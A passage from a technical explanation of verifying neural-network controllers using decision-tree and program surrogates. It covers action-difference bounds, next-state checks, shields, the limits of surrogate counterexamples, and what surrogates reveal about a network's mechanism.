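The difference between the two actions acts as a disturbance, and the tree's proof holds for disturbances of up to 0.5. If the difference is proven to stay below 0.5 for every state in $[-1, 1]$, the network is therefore safe too. The faulty network fails this condition because its action differs from the tree's by 1 in states above 0.9. If other disturbances account for 0.2 of the margin, only 0.3 remains for the difference between the actions. In systems where the action is not simply added to the state, the comparison must use the actions' effects on the next state.

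The bound must hold for every state in the invariant, including states that the tree's runs never visit, because the network's actions may lead to them. A network verifier can prove the bound one leaf at a time, since the tree's action is constant within each leaf. Each query concerns a single decision, and current verifiers can often handle such queries for small control networks.

However, a limit on the difference in actions can reject a safe network. The tree's action jumps from $0.5$ to $-0.5$ at $x = 0$. A network with a continuous output cannot jump, so it must differ from the tree by 0.5 or nearly 0.5 somewhere close to zero, and no bound below 0.5 can hold. A bound of exactly 0.5 is enough because the margin includes its endpoint. The difference near zero is harmless, since both $0.5$ and $-0.5$ are safe there.

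A more precise approach keeps the tree's invariant and checks the network's next state directly. In the running example, every action with

$$-1 - 0.9x \;\le\; \pi_N(x) \;\le\; 1 - 0.9x$$

keeps the state in $[-1, 1]$. At $x = 0.1$ this allows anything from $-1.09$ to $0.91$, and at $x = 0.95$ anything from $-1.855$ to $0.145$. If the network stays within these limits throughout the interval, it is safe forever. The proof then relies on the tree only for the invariant, which is usually the hardest part to find. A failed check does not always mean that the network is unsafe, because it may have a different invariant of its own.

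A shield needs no comparison between the network and the tree, since a monitor replaces any action it cannot prove safe. With the tree as the fallback, the monitor rejects $+0.5$ at $x = 0.95$ and plays $-0.5$. The combined system is safe, but without the monitor the network would fail from the same 5 per cent of starts. Zhu and colleagues propose the shield because the program's proof "does not automatically lift" to the network, which may behave in ways the simpler program does not capture.

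### When the surrogate fails

A counterexample found in the tree does not necessarily apply to the network either. Bastani and colleagues' decision tree for toy Pong could miss the ball from a start near the edge of the screen, but the network did not fail from that start. This suggests that the tree chose a bad action because it imitated the network imperfectly. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot know whether the network has other counterexamples.

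Such an error is easy to construct in the running example. Suppose distillation puts the tree's threshold at $-0.7$ instead of 0. From $-0.6$, the tree plays $-0.5$ and moves the state to $-1.04$, which is unsafe. The faulty network plays $+0.5$ from the same state and stays safe. Repairing the tree's threshold would remove this failure without revealing the network's failure at 0.95.

The surrogate's counterexamples are still useful for testing the original network. In a deterministic environment, one simulated run from the same start shows whether the network fails too. If it does, the network is unsafe. If it doesn't, the run clears only that start. Solvers can find failures that ordinary simulation misses, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found with their taxi. Starts taken from counterexamples may therefore be better tests than random ones, but they cannot reveal mistakes that the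 surrogate did not copy.

### What a surrogate reveals about the network's workings

A readable surrogate can suggest how a network makes its decisions. Zhu and colleagues write that their pendulum program, $a = -12.05\eta - 5.87\omega$, can help people interpret the network intuitively. It suggests that the network pushes against the lean and responds about twice as strongly to the angle as to the angular velocity. One can test this by changing each input slightly and measuring how the network's action changes. If the ratio of the two responses is very different from the program's, the program describes the network poorly, even if it controls the pendulum well.

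Farooq and Iqbal make a similar case for their drone trees. The distance to the nearest target accounts for 18 per cent of the tests, the number of drones in communication range for 12 per cent, and the distance to the boundary for 9 per cent. They call this an interpretable audit trail for the controller's behaviour. But they calculated many of these features specifically for the trees, which agreed with the networks much less often without them. The frequencies describe the trees, not necessarily the networks, which may calculate the same distances or rely on other quantities that vary with them.

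An exact conversion gives more direct evidence about the original network. In the trees of Monke and colleagues, each level corresponds to one unit of the network, so the path to a leaf records which units are on. The leaf contains the linear function that the network applies to inputs reaching that leaf, and its coefficients show how much each input variable affects the output. Monke and colleagues treat these coefficients as the true explanation and find that popular explanation methods give different answers. They concede that "importance" has several meanings, so the comparison may favour their definition.

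They also propose using the network and its tree to test explanation methods. The two models behave identically, so a method that does not depend on the implementation should give the same explanation for both. Such a method may describe behaviour well, but it cannot distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

Different mechanisms can choose the same actions even in the running example. The tree compares $x$ with 0. Another program could contain a model of the dynamics, predict the next state for both actions and choose the action that brings the state closer to 0. For $x > 0$, the prediction $0.9x - 0.5$ is closer to 0 than $0.9x + 0.5$, so this program chooses $-0.5$. For $x < 0$ it chooses $+0.5$. If it also resolves the tie at 0 in favour of $+0.5$, it matches the tree in every state.

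One program looks ahead to a target and the other only applies a threshold, but every proof about the closed loop holds for both. Such a proof therefore cannot show whether a network has an aim, such as staying near 0. Changing the environment could reveal the difference between the two programs. If the motor's direction were reversed and the first program received the new dynamics, it would reverse its pushes, while the threshold rule would keep pushing the wrong way. For a trained network, researchers could run similar experiments or look for the predicted next state in its internal values.
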